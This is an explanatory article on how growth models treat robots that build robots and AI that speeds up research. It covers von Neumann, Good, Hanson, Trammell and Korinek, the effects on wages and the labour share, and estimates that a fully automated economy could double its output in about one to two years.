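# Robots that make robots: self-improving automation in models of economic growth

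## The scenario and the growth theory needed to follow it

Self-improving automation is a hypothetical stage of economic development in which machines produce more machines and do the research that makes later machines better. Economists study it with growth theory, which explains why output rises over time and how fast. In standard growth theory, two shortages limit growth. The number of workers grows slowly, so there are eventually too few people to operate new machines. New ideas, which let the same workers and machines produce more, take a lot of research to find. Robots able to do all physical work would ease the shortage of workers, and AI able to do research would ease the shortage of ideas.

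### The scenario

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives a short version of the scenario in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He supposes that people build the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", in factories with human workers. Those robots then take over the supply chain, digging and refining minerals, driving the trucks and running the factories. They build more robots, which join the same work or build chip plants and data centres.

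Altman also describes AI that speeds up research, including research on AI itself. He calls researchers' use of today's AI tools to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he distinguishes this from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. If this kind of AI also improves the design of robots, each generation of robots is more numerous and better than the one before.

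Altman published the essay on 10 June 2025 and thought that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. He did not estimate how long a million robots would take to build the next million. His company has a commercial interest in the outcome. The essay is a sketch, and its main ideas are much older.

### Von Neumann, Good and Hanson

In December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures at the University of Illinois that Arthur Burks later edited into the book *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Von Neumann tried to reconcile this with the fact that living organisms reproduce and have become more elaborate over many generations.

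Von Neumann's answer was a design with four parts: a constructor that builds whatever a coded description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller that switches the constructor and the copier on in turn, and the description itself. The controller has the copier make two copies of the description. The constructor uses up one copy as it builds the new machine, and the controller then attaches the other to the new machine and releases it. If the description covers the constructor, copier and controller, the offspring can repeat the whole process. Burks added that making two copies leaves the parent without a description, so only one machine can still reproduce. If the copier makes three, the parent keeps one, and the number of machines able to reproduce doubles each round.

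Von Neumann thought that a machine needed some minimum number of parts, probably millions, to make others as complex as itself. Above that size, he said, the process "can become explosive", meaning that each machine could make others more capable than itself. He asked whether an automaton can build exact copies of itself, and whether a line of automata can progress from less efficient to more efficient types. He expected to prove that copying is possible, and Burks showed how to complete the design. He thought that any answer about progress would mean little without a clearer definition of efficiency. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, reports that he wanted them to do useful work as well as reproduce. His early model postponed the question of energy and placed the automaton among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts. He conceded that by assuming the parts he had set aside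 half of the problem, perhaps the more important half. In an economy, mining, refining and power generation have to supply the parts and energy.

The British mathematician I. J. Good considered improvement without copying. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion assumes that each improvement is not much harder to find than the last. Otherwise, the steps get smaller and progress fades.

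In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson adds intelligent machines to a standard growth model, alongside ordinary computers and other capital. The machines can do the same jobs as people, and Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years. While intelligent machines cost more than they earn, nobody builds them, and world output grows by 4.3 percent a year, doubling every 16 years. Once they become cheap enough, their number grows as fast as the demand for labour requires, and world output grows by 45 percent a year, doubling every 18 months.

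The jump occurs because the falling price of computing affects a far larger part of the economy after the change. In Hanson's numbers, computers account for about 2 percent of output before the change, while computers and machine workers together account for 27 percent afterwards. If jobs that only humans can do keep a 5 percent share, the doubling time lengthens to 27 months. In another version of Hanson's model, costs fall with accumulated production experience instead of at a fixed rate. Reducing the share of human labour from 25 to 24 percent in that version replaced steady growth with growth that accelerates without end. Hanson called his parameter values conservative, but the model assumes that new machines are ready for use at once and never wear out, both of which favour fast growth.

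### Why more machines alone do not sustain growth

Economists summarise an economy's capacity with a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of inputs. The most common version, the Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is a year's output, capital K is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment, and labour L is the work that people do. The technology level A measures how much output a given amount of capital and labour yields. The capital exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent, about one third in standard models. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling capital and labour together doubles output, a property that economists call constant returns to scale. In a competitive market each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, so α is also the share of income that goes to the owners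 of capital. The rest, 1 − α, is the labour share.

With A = 1 and α = 1/3, output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker. Suppose the workforce and technology stay fixed while the economy turns 24 percent of its output into new machines every year and 6 percent of the existing machines wear out.

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | New machines | Machines that wear out | Growth of output that year |
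|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0% |

Eight times as many machines produce only twice as much output, because the same workers have to operate them all. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. But wear rises in proportion to the number of machines. At eight machines per worker, replacing worn-out equipment absorbs all saving and growth stops. If the economy saved 48 percent instead, growth would still stop, at about 23 machines per worker and with output 41 percent higher. In the Solow model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, saving determines how rich an economy becomes but cannot keep it growing.

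A rising technology level, A, can sustain growth in output per person. If A rises by about 1.3 percent a year, output per person rises by 2 percent a year in the long run. Roughly 1.3 points come directly from better technology, and the other 0.7 come from the additional machines that the higher output pays for.

Growth at the technological frontier has also been about 2 percent a year historically. In the United States, output per person rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, close to 2 percent a year throughout, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*, a survey by the economist Charles Jones. Electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this time without visibly changing the trend, as Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), though he thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will change it. *Growth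 Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist by an editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent.

The division of income has also been steady, with workers across the developed world receiving about two thirds and owners of capital about one third. Economists call the constant growth rate and the constant labour share "Kaldor facts", after Nicholas Kaldor, who identified them in 1957. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that growth has been constant only in the industrial era and was far slower before the Industrial Revolution.

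### Substitutes and complements

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes in advance how well machines can substitute for workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers use σ percent more of it relative to the other. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a longer guide, illustrates σ with household goods. Food and other goods are gross complements, with σ below 1, so when food was scarce, its price rose enough that people spent a larger share of their income on it. Factory-made and handmade goods are gross substitutes, with σ above 1, so as factory goods became plentiful, people spent a larger share of their income on them. At the extreme, left and right shoes have σ = 0, since an extra left shoe is useless by itself.

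A more general production function allows any value of σ:

Y = A [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

At σ = 1 it reduces to the Cobb-Douglas form. The table gives output per worker, with the labour share in brackets, as capital per worker increases, again with A = 1 and α = 1/3.

| Capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (67%) | 1.00 (67%) | 1.00 (67%) |
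| 8 | 1.41 (94%) | 2.00 (67%) | 2.59 (41%) |
| 64 | 1.49 (99%) | 4.00 (67%) | 11.1 (20%) |
| 1,000 | 1.50 (almost 100%) | 10.0 (67%) | 126 (6%) |

With σ = 0.5, output never exceeds 1.5, however many machines the economy builds, and nearly all income goes to the scarce workers. With σ = 2, every additional machine adds at least one ninth of a unit of output, and the labour share falls towards zero. Capital can then drive growth by itself, provided that the machines are productive enough. In the earlier example they would not be, because 24 percent of one ninth is 2.7 percent, less than the 6 percent of capital that wears out.

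According to Trammell and Korinek, most estimates for the present economy put σ at or below 1. When σ is below 1, making machines more effective has the same effect as adding more machines and runs into the same ceiling, so only technology that makes workers more effective can sustain growth. Trammell and Korinek therefore see the central question as whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

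### Exponential, accelerating and hyperbolic growth

If capital did become such a substitute, growth could take several forms. Exponential growth has a constant yearly percentage rate. In accelerating growth, the rate itself keeps rising. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises so fast that the equation gives infinite output at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Each path in the table starts at 100 with growth of 2 percent a year, compounded continuously. In the accelerating column, the rate rises by 0.04 percentage points a year. In the hyperbolic column, it is proportional to output, so it doubles when output doubles.

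| Year | Exponential | Accelerating | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) | 100 (2%) |
| 25 | 165 (2%) | 187 (3%) | 200 (4%) |
| 40 | 223 (2%) | 306 (3.6%) | 500 (10%) |
| 49 | 266 (2%) | 431 (4%) | 5,000 (100%) |
| 50 | 272 (2%) | 448 (4%) | infinite |
| 100 | 739 (2%) | 5,460 (6%) | none |

For 25 years the hyperbolic and accelerating paths are hard to tell apart, and noisy data would make this harder. No real economy can reach infinite output. Trammell and Korinek treat the hyperbolic curve as a description of a limited period, which ends when land, energy or something else runs short.

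Good's argument depends on which of these curves applies. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 column by four economists including Davidson and Halperin, describes an earlier model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which a machine's rate of improvement depends on its current capability. With decreasing returns, each gain is harder to achieve than the last and growth decays towards zero. With increasing returns, capability goes to infinity in finite time. Exponential growth is the boundary between these two cases.

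Many writers on AI use "explosive growth" to mean output growing by more than 30 percent a year. Davidson and colleagues use it to mean increasing returns, whatever the current growth rate, and they note that an economy only just past the threshold for increasing returns might take many decades to show it.

### Copying and improving

The robot scenario adds two feedback loops to the one in today's economy, where part of output is invested in machines and the machines raise output. Diminishing returns weaken this existing loop until only new technology keeps growth going.

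Self-replicating capital consists of machines that together can build more of themselves without human labour. How fast it grows depends on the replication rate r, the value of new machines that one unit of machines can build in a year. If r is 1, no robots wear out and all output goes into new robots, then 1,000 robots become 2,000 after one year, 4,000 after two and 8,000 after three. This growth is very fast, but its rate stays constant at 100% a year.

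The other loop is self-improving capital, meaning machines doing the research that makes the next ones better or cheaper. Better machines can raise r. If r rises from 1 to 2 to 3 in successive years, the same thousand robots become 2,000, then 6,000, then 24,000, and growth accelerates.

The loops do not depend on each other, and their effects differ. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically and push the labour share towards zero, ending both of Kaldor's regularities. Automating research alone has a less certain effect in their models. It might accelerate growth if many machines can usefully work on research in parallel, but other limits on research could keep the growth rate bounded. Better robot designs add little to output until someone builds the robots, and as long as building them takes human workers, the number of workers limits how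 fast the improvements spread.

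## Machines that make machines in a model of production

Suppose that robots can do every job that people do, including the job of building robots. The simplest production function for such an economy adds the output of machines to the output of workers:

Y = rK + bL

Here b is what one worker produces in a year, and r is what one unit of machines produces. The economy can turn any of its output into new machines, so r is also the replication rate. Trammell and Korinek start from this case. An extra robot adds r to output whether or not a worker is free to operate it, so the diminishing returns of the Solow model disappear.

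If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share d of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines changes by s(rK + bL) − dK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

growth of capital = sr − d + sbL/K

The last term comes from human workers, whose output also pays for machines. It shrinks towards zero as machines multiply, and growth settles at sr − d. If r is 0.5, and the economy reinvests half of its output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, growth is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 20 percent a year. With continuous compounding, the stock of machines doubles about every 3.5 years. In the table, robots start out producing 10 and people 100.

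| Year | Robots' output | Workers' output | Growth of total output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 24.5% | 91% |
| 5 | 242 | 100 | 21.5% | 29% |
| 10 | 873 | 100 | 20.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 7,246 | 100 | 20.1% | 1% |

Workers keep producing 100 and earning 100, so their pay stays flat while their share of income falls almost to zero. The growth rate is sensitive to all three numbers. An economy that invested only 24 percent of its output, as in the earlier Solow example, would grow by 7 percent a year. If r were below 0.1, reinvesting half of the robots' output would not replace the robots that wear out.

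The essay *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* objects that capital income can dwarf wages only if the return on capital exceeds depreciation plus whatever savers require for waiting, at every level of accumulation. Fast progress raises depreciation because it makes last year's AI obsolete. In the example, growth stops if owners have to replace a quarter of their machines every year. But the same progress also makes new machines more productive. If r rose to 1 at the same time, the economy would still grow by 25 percent a year. Obsolescence stops growth only if it rises faster than the extra investment that better machines make possible.

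### Rising replication rates and the supply of saving

Now suppose that better designs raise r by 10 percent a year. After about seven years, r has doubled to 1 and growth has risen from 20 to 45 percent a year. After another seven, growth is 95 percent a year. Growth accelerates but is not hyperbolic, because r improves at a steady pace regardless of how much the economy produces, so output stays finite at every date.

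Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect inventors to work on r. While workers are the scarce input, inventions that make workers more productive tend to be the most profitable. Once robots can replace workers, it is typically efficient to develop only inventions that make machines more productive, if both kinds cost the same.

Growth like this requires people to keep investing, and one might expect them to save less as they become rich. The standard theory of saving gives a rule for how fast people choose to let their consumption grow:

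growth of consumption = (r − d − ρ)/η

The interest rate is r − d, because the owner of a machine earns r and loses d to wear. ρ measures impatience, and η measures how strongly people dislike consuming less now in order to consume more later. If ρ is 2 percent, η is 2 and the other numbers are as in the example, people choose growth of 21.5 percent a year and invest 53 percent of output. If η is 10, they choose growth of 4.3 percent and invest 19 percent.

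Preferences strongly affect the speed of growth, but they do not prevent acceleration as long as η stays fixed. As r rises, the share of output that people invest may fall, but it levels off near 1/η, which is a half when η is 2 and a tenth when η is 10. The product sr therefore keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek identify one exception. If η increases without limit as people get richer, and quickly enough, people will not postpone consumption even at a very high interest rate, and growth stops accelerating.

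Growth also depends on who saves. In Gasteiger and Prettner's *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (2020), the young save from their wages and the old live off their savings, so wages are the only source of investment. Robots lower wages, which reduces investment, and the economy stagnates even though capital has no diminishing returns. Berg, Buffie and Zanna question this view of saving in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (2018). Criticising similar models by Jeffrey Sachs and co-authors, they note that most regular wage earners in the United States live from one pay cheque to the next. If the owners of capital do most of the saving, falling wages do not cut off investment in new robots.

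*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats the end of dependence on workers' savings as a separate transition from the technical ability to automate. In the simple model above, robot owners can pay for replication by themselves once the share of robot income they reinvest, multiplied by r, exceeds d. If r is 0.5 and d is 5 percent, reinvesting a tenth of robot income keeps the stock from shrinking.

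### When firms start to build robots

Robots may be technically possible long before anyone wants to buy them. Trammell and Korinek, building on Hanson's model, work out when firms begin to. Firms can use capital as equipment, which somebody has to operate, or as robots, which do the operating:

Y = A(zK)^α [L + θ(1−z)K]^(1−α)

Here z is the share of capital that firms use as equipment, and θ is the work that one robot does relative to one person, counting one unit of capital as one robot. Doing one person's work therefore takes 1/θ units of robot capital.

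At first all capital is equipment. One more unit of equipment adds αY/K to output. A unit of capital in robot form would replace θ workers, each of whom earns (1−α)Y/L. Building robots pays when θ(1−α)Y/L exceeds αY/K, which rearranges to

K/L > α/(θ(1−α))

When α is one third, the right-hand side is half of 1/θ. Firms start to build robots when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot that can do one worker's job. If such a robot costs $400,000, the threshold is $200,000 of capital per worker.

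Robots can become worthwhile because engineers make them cheaper, or because ordinary growth raises capital per worker, and wages with it. If capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year and robots cost ten times too much, firms start buying them after about 115 years without any progress in robotics. Trammell and Korinek conclude that as long as somebody can build machines that do all work, at whatever cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. The argument assumes that robots can do every job, since the model uses a single θ for all of them. It would fail if there were a task that no robot could do at any price.

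Past the threshold, firms put a share α of each new unit of capital into equipment and the rest into robots. Output then becomes

Y = cA[θ^(1−α) K + θ^(−α) L], with c = α^α (1−α)^(1−α)

This is the function rK + bL again, with r equal to cAθ^(1−α). If α is one third, robots that do ten times as much work per unit of capital multiply r by about 4.6.

Crossing the threshold does not by itself bring fast growth. In the earlier Solow economy, which invested 24 percent of output and lost 6 percent of its capital to wear each year, r has to exceed 0.25 before robots can sustain growth on their own. If that economy is growing by 2 percent a year when it reaches the threshold, r is only about 0.11. If only A improved, at the usual 1.3 percent a year, r would take about 60 years to reach 0.25. Cheaper robots or higher saving would shorten that time.

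### Two earlier models with robots

Erling Steigum and Klaus Prettner had already added robots to standard growth models with much the same production function, treating equipment and robots as separate stocks of capital.

In Steigum's (2011) *Robotics and Growth*, households choose how much to save. Depending on the parameter values, the economy either settles into a steady state, as in the Solow model, or grows forever. In the second case, the growth rate depends on technology and people's preferences, and a subsidy to saving raises it permanently, unlike in the Solow model. Growth can continue forever even if robots are very good but imperfect substitutes for workers.

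Mistlbacher's (2022) master's thesis at TU Wien, *Robotics and Growth with Electricity and Taxation*, rebuilds the model with perfect substitution and works out how each part grows over time. Robots grow fastest, then equipment and output, then consumption, and all approach the rate given by the saving rule above. The thesis also corrects an error in Steigum's printed formula for the growth of output per worker, which affects the approach to the long-run rate but not the rate itself.

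In *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, Prettner (2017) starts from the Solow model and also finds that the economy can grow forever without technological progress. In his model, faster population growth lowers long-run growth because, with the linear function, machines per person grow at sr − d minus the population growth rate.

Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, object that savers do not care whether their money buys equipment or robots, so both must earn the same return. They argue that ignoring this invalidates Prettner's main findings, and calculate that the model greatly overestimates the fall in the American labour share over the previous 50 years. Perpetual growth does not depend on the mistake, since the adoption model above gives equipment and robots the same return and still grows forever when sr exceeds d. The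 objection matters more when such a model is used to explain past data, from a period when robots that could replace any worker did not exist.

### Replication in the robot industry alone

These models all treat the economy as one large factory in which robots can work anywhere. In *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (2021), Debraj Ray and Dilip Mookherjee ask how much of the economy has to run without people. Their model has many industries that make consumer goods and three others that make machines, robots and education. Each industry combines machines with tasks, which either people or robots can do. At the start, robots may be far too expensive for most tasks. Technology never improves, and machines and tasks may be strong complements in every industry, with σ well below 1.

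Their condition for self-replication applies only to the robot industry. If robots did all the tasks in that industry and machines were almost free, the industry would have to use less than one unit of robot work for each unit it supplied. When this condition holds, the price of robots relative to machines has a maximum, because robot makers can always staff their factories with robots. Wages can rise past that maximum. As people save and machines accumulate, workers become scarcer and more expensive relative to machines, and firms in one industry after another replace them with robots.

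Ray and Mookherjee illustrate this with σ at 0.5 in the robot industry and equal weights on machines and tasks. The condition then holds if θ, the work of one robot relative to one person, is above a half. Solving their price equation shows that the limits on the robot price and the wage rise steeply as θ falls towards a half. At θ = 1, neither can exceed 5.8 times the rental of a machine. At θ = 0.6, the limits are 66 times the rental for the robot price and 110 times for the wage. At θ = 0.5 there is no limit, nobody ever builds robots, and workers keep half of national income permanently.

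For other values of σ, the condition always holds when σ in the robot industry is at least 1. Below 1 it requires

θ > (1−α)^(σ/(1−σ))

With α at one third, robots need to do at least 67 percent of a person's work if σ is 0.5, but only 20 percent if σ is 0.8.

The result also requires that some households are patient enough to keep accumulating wealth, and that the pattern of spending settles down as people get richer instead of shifting for ever towards goods that need human workers. With these conditions met, income per person grows without limit, every growing industry approaches full automation, and the labour share tends to zero. The process is gradual, and at any date people may still do most of the work in some industries. It does not lead to a singularity, because in the long run the economy behaves like the linear function with a constant r.

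In a model with one industry, estimates that put σ at or below 1 rule out growth driven by capital. Here, every industry can have σ below 1 while the whole economy behaves as if σ were above 1, because robots gradually replace human labor in each production function. Whether capital can drive growth then depends on a fact about one industry that nobody can determine from national statistics.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ray and Mookherjee (2020) list four ways the labour share could avoid falling to zero. Self-replication may fail, in which case robots become more expensive as wages rise. Full automation may be impossible in some industries. Richer consumers may spend a growing share of their income on things that people make, and technical progress may favour human workers. They also prove a converse for the first case, that the labour share stays above some positive minimum if machines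 and tasks are complements throughout the economy and the robot industry cannot replicate itself.

Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which machines make all capital goods but consumer goods still need people. If the consumer industry has a Cobb-Douglas production function, consumption grows α times as fast as capital. In the opening example, capital would grow by 20 percent a year and consumption by about 6.7 percent, and workers would keep a constant share of income. If σ in consumer goods is above 1, the labour share falls as before, and if it is below 1, the shortage of workers limits consumption. Fast growth with a stable labour share therefore requires σ to be exactly 1, so Trammell and Korinek set the case aside.

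### What happens to pay

In most of these models the labour share tends to zero. The average wage need not fall, because it equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, and output grows explosively. In the earlier table for σ = 2, the wage rises about elevenfold between the first row and the last, even as the labour share falls towards zero. With perfect substitution, the wage does not change. It rises when σ = 2 because each extra machine still makes an hour of human work slightly more valuable, and the number of extra machines is enormous. *Perpetual growth, distribution, and robots* describes a Solow-like model in which the wage also rises while the labour share falls.

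Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as natives, wages return to their old level once firms have built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain from trading with them, though the natives who compete with them most closely may lose.

When there are many occupations, the result depends on the jobs where people are hardest to replace. Ray and Mookherjee show that all wages grow without limit if retraining costs stay bounded and the last people in some occupations, or along some sequence of occupations, become arbitrarily valuable compared with robots. If the value of people relative to robots stays below a fixed ratio in every occupation, wages have an upper limit. Korinek has suggested that customers may still want a human being for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight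 of AI. Trammell and Korinek add that total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero since motor vehicles and motorboats replaced them.

Wages fall when investors put capital into robots instead of the tools and buildings that make workers productive. In the adoption model, the wage after the threshold is proportional to Aθ^(−α). With the usual exponent of one third, if robots become ten times better and A does not change, the wage drops by more than half. To offset this, A has to grow at least α times as fast as θ, or a third as fast. Hoon (2019) finds the same effect when firms can convert existing machines into robots. If the robots add to the supply of labour, the real wage drops at once and stays lower for good, even as capital accumulates. If they multiply what workers do, the wage may fall or rise at first but then grows steadily.

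This is also why a tax on robots raises the wage in Mistlbacher's model. Investors move back towards ordinary equipment, which makes each worker more productive, but the economy grows more slowly. An electricity tax has the same effect only if robots use sufficiently more power than ordinary equipment.

The speed of automation also matters. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy where machines gradually become able to do more tasks. While capital is plentiful relative to those tasks, workers concentrate on the remaining ones and automation raises their pay. If automation outpaces the growth of capital, there are eventually too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so people have to do some of them too and earn no more than a machine would. In a simplified version, with capital and labour in the same units and four units of capital for each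 unit of labour, this happens once machines can do 80 percent of tasks. With nine units of capital, it happens at 90 percent.

In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, automation is slow enough for capital to keep up. In their baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AI able to do all the work that people do), wages grow slightly and then collapse before full automation, while output ends up growing by 18 percent a year. In another scenario, a burst of automation causes a similar collapse, but further automation is slow, so capital catches up, labour becomes scarce again around year nine, and wages recover. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) calls this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and notes that wages can fall even if full automation never happens.

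Trammell and Korinek think the initial rise in wages is a robust result. They are less sure that wages would end up as low as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Today's data fit several production functions equally well, and these imply very different wages once machines can do everything.

Berg and colleagues study how long workers might have to wait for wages to recover. Robots in their model replace labour but complement traditional capital such as buildings and ordinary machinery. Only capitalists, and skilled workers in some versions, save. They raise the productivity of robots once and trace the effects in four variants, in which robots compete for all tasks, for some tasks, only with unskilled workers, or only in one sector. Income per person rises by 30 to 240 percent in the long run, and inequality increases in every variant. In the benchmark, the real wage falls at first,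 then recovers as investors add traditional capital for the larger workforce of people and robots to use, which may take generations. Small improvements in robots produce large gains in output if robots and people are very close substitutes.

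## Calculating how fast an automated industry could double

Growth in the simple robot economy depends largely on the replication rate, r. The examples so far have used invented values of r, but several researchers have estimated it from data on existing industry. They usually conclude that a fully automated economy could double about once a year, compared with once every few decades for today's economy.

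### From directed workers to tiny machines

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the change into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that they call rough. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

At first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch them and advise each one in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would double output per worker, that better-run firms would triple it, and that people moving from desk jobs to manual work would double it again, for a total gain of about ten times. This gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

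Robots then replace the human workers, and factories and machines together become self-replicating capital, which is the stage r describes. Eventually the machines become very small. Small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and can absorb material more quickly.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start later and move more slowly than the improvement of AI itself. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but producing millions of robots takes years.

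### Dividing a year's output by the capital that made it

To estimate r, Davidson and Hadshar compare what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value (their sales minus the materials and services they bought) using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. Each dollar of capital yielded 48 cents that year, so manufacturers would need about 2.1 years to produce the value of their own capital.

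This division leaves out two effects that partly cancel. New factories would start producing before the 2.1 years were over, which shortens the doubling time to 1.4 years with continuous compounding. But if 10 percent of capital wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

Davidson and Hadshar add their own corrections. They think it matters little that complex factories often take more than a year to build. Robots would have to replace the human labour that now makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but Davidson and Hadshar think the ability to run automated factories day and night more than compensates. They also expect that AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. These corrections bring the estimate to about one year or less.

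The allowance for better management accounts for most of the estimated speedup, but plant data suggest it should be much smaller. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, examines these data in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Plants at the 90th percentile get roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant does. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could supply, such as management and software. Closing a third of the 50 percent gap would raise output by about 17 percent and shorten the doubling time from 2.1 years to 1.8.

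Manufacturing also cannot double by itself. More factories need more mines, power stations and buildings, which other industries provide. Many manufacturers make food or medicine instead of machines, so their output cannot become new capital unless they change what they make.

### A robot that pays for itself

In their other estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots able to do any manual job appear tomorrow. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot controlled by good AI could work three times as many hours and produce twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

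They think this is too fast, because the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that built it. Owners typically spread that cost over about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each year's robots would have to cover the whole cost of new factories, so the factory part of the price would be ten times higher. If factories account for a fifth of the price today, a robot needs about 1.1 years to pay for itself and its share of the new factories. If they account for half, it needs 1.6 years, and if they account for all of it, two years.

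Davidson and Hadshar calculate a doubling time of one to two years. They then allow for AI doing the office and design work that people do now, which might halve the cost, and again get about a year or less. They trust this estimate less than the one from factory data. In their appendix, they conclude that doubling would take "a few years", longer than the one year in their main text.

A robot would also earn $240,000 a year only while human workers are scarce, and the price of manual work would fall as millions of robots began doing it. A short payback time doesn't mean that the economy doubles as quickly. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces workers at $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. But he finds that the whole economy takes about a year to double, because the robots need buildings, machinery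 and power stations that take much longer to reproduce.

### Von Neumann's growth rate in an economy with two goods

Economists can count everything that robots need by using input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. These tables record what each industry buys from every other, such as the ore, coal and electricity that steelmakers use. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Von Neumann, who also designed the self-reproducing automaton, worked out how to calculate the fastest such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything.

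Suppose that an economy makes only machines and power plants, and that neither wears out. To build one machine a year, it needs a stock of 0.6 machines and 0.4 power plants. To build one power plant a year, it needs 1.0 machines and 0.5 power plants. If it builds M machines and P power plants a year, it needs

machines in use = 0.6M + 1.0P

power plants in use = 0.4M + 0.5P

In balanced growth both stocks grow at the same rate g, so M is g times the number of machines and P is g times the number of power plants:

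M = g(0.6M + P)

P = g(0.4M + 0.5P)

Eliminating M and P leaves (1/g)² − 1.1(1/g) − 0.1 = 0. The positive solution is 1/g = 1.184, so g is 0.844, or about 84 percent a year. At this growth rate, the economy needs 584 power plants for every 1,000 machines. With these stocks, it builds 844 machines and 493 power plants a year and leaves nothing idle. If new units start work at once, the economy doubles in about ten months.

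This economy's r is 84 percent, calculated from what each industry needs. Wear and consumption reduce growth just as they did in the simple robot economy. If 10 percent of both stocks wore out each year, growth would fall to 74 percent. If people consumed half of the output instead, it would fall to 42 percent.

An economy that starts with the wrong mix has to correct it before it can grow this fast. With 1,000 machines and only 292 power plants, the economy could spend about four months building only power plants, until it had 584. The number of machines would not grow during that time.

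### Estimates from 400 industries

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies von Neumann's method to the 2017 American input-output tables, covering 402 industries. It finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year. Today, people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, whereas an economy that can build its own workers can reinvest far more.

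The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of the industries and adds two new ones that make robots and run data centres. In the model, robots and computing replace the workers in every industry. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and that one AI server can do the thinking of more than a hundred people. The table gives doubling times in years. Each row includes the corrections in the rows above it, and "round the clock" allows for maintenance and other unavoidable stops.

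| Assumption | Today's working hours | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment waits one month and buildings six months before producing | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption makes the largest difference. The last row uses the rule for saving from the previous section. Binder cites estimates of η, people's reluctance to postpone consumption, between about 1 and 2, which would mean they reinvest between half and all of output. He calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the flow of goods to consumers.

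Robots make up only 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy, and data centres 0.5 percent. Machinery makes up 17 percent, compared with 1.1 percent today, and construction 19.5 percent, compared with 4.7 percent. Binder writes in the article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But in his technical results, that increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's working hours.

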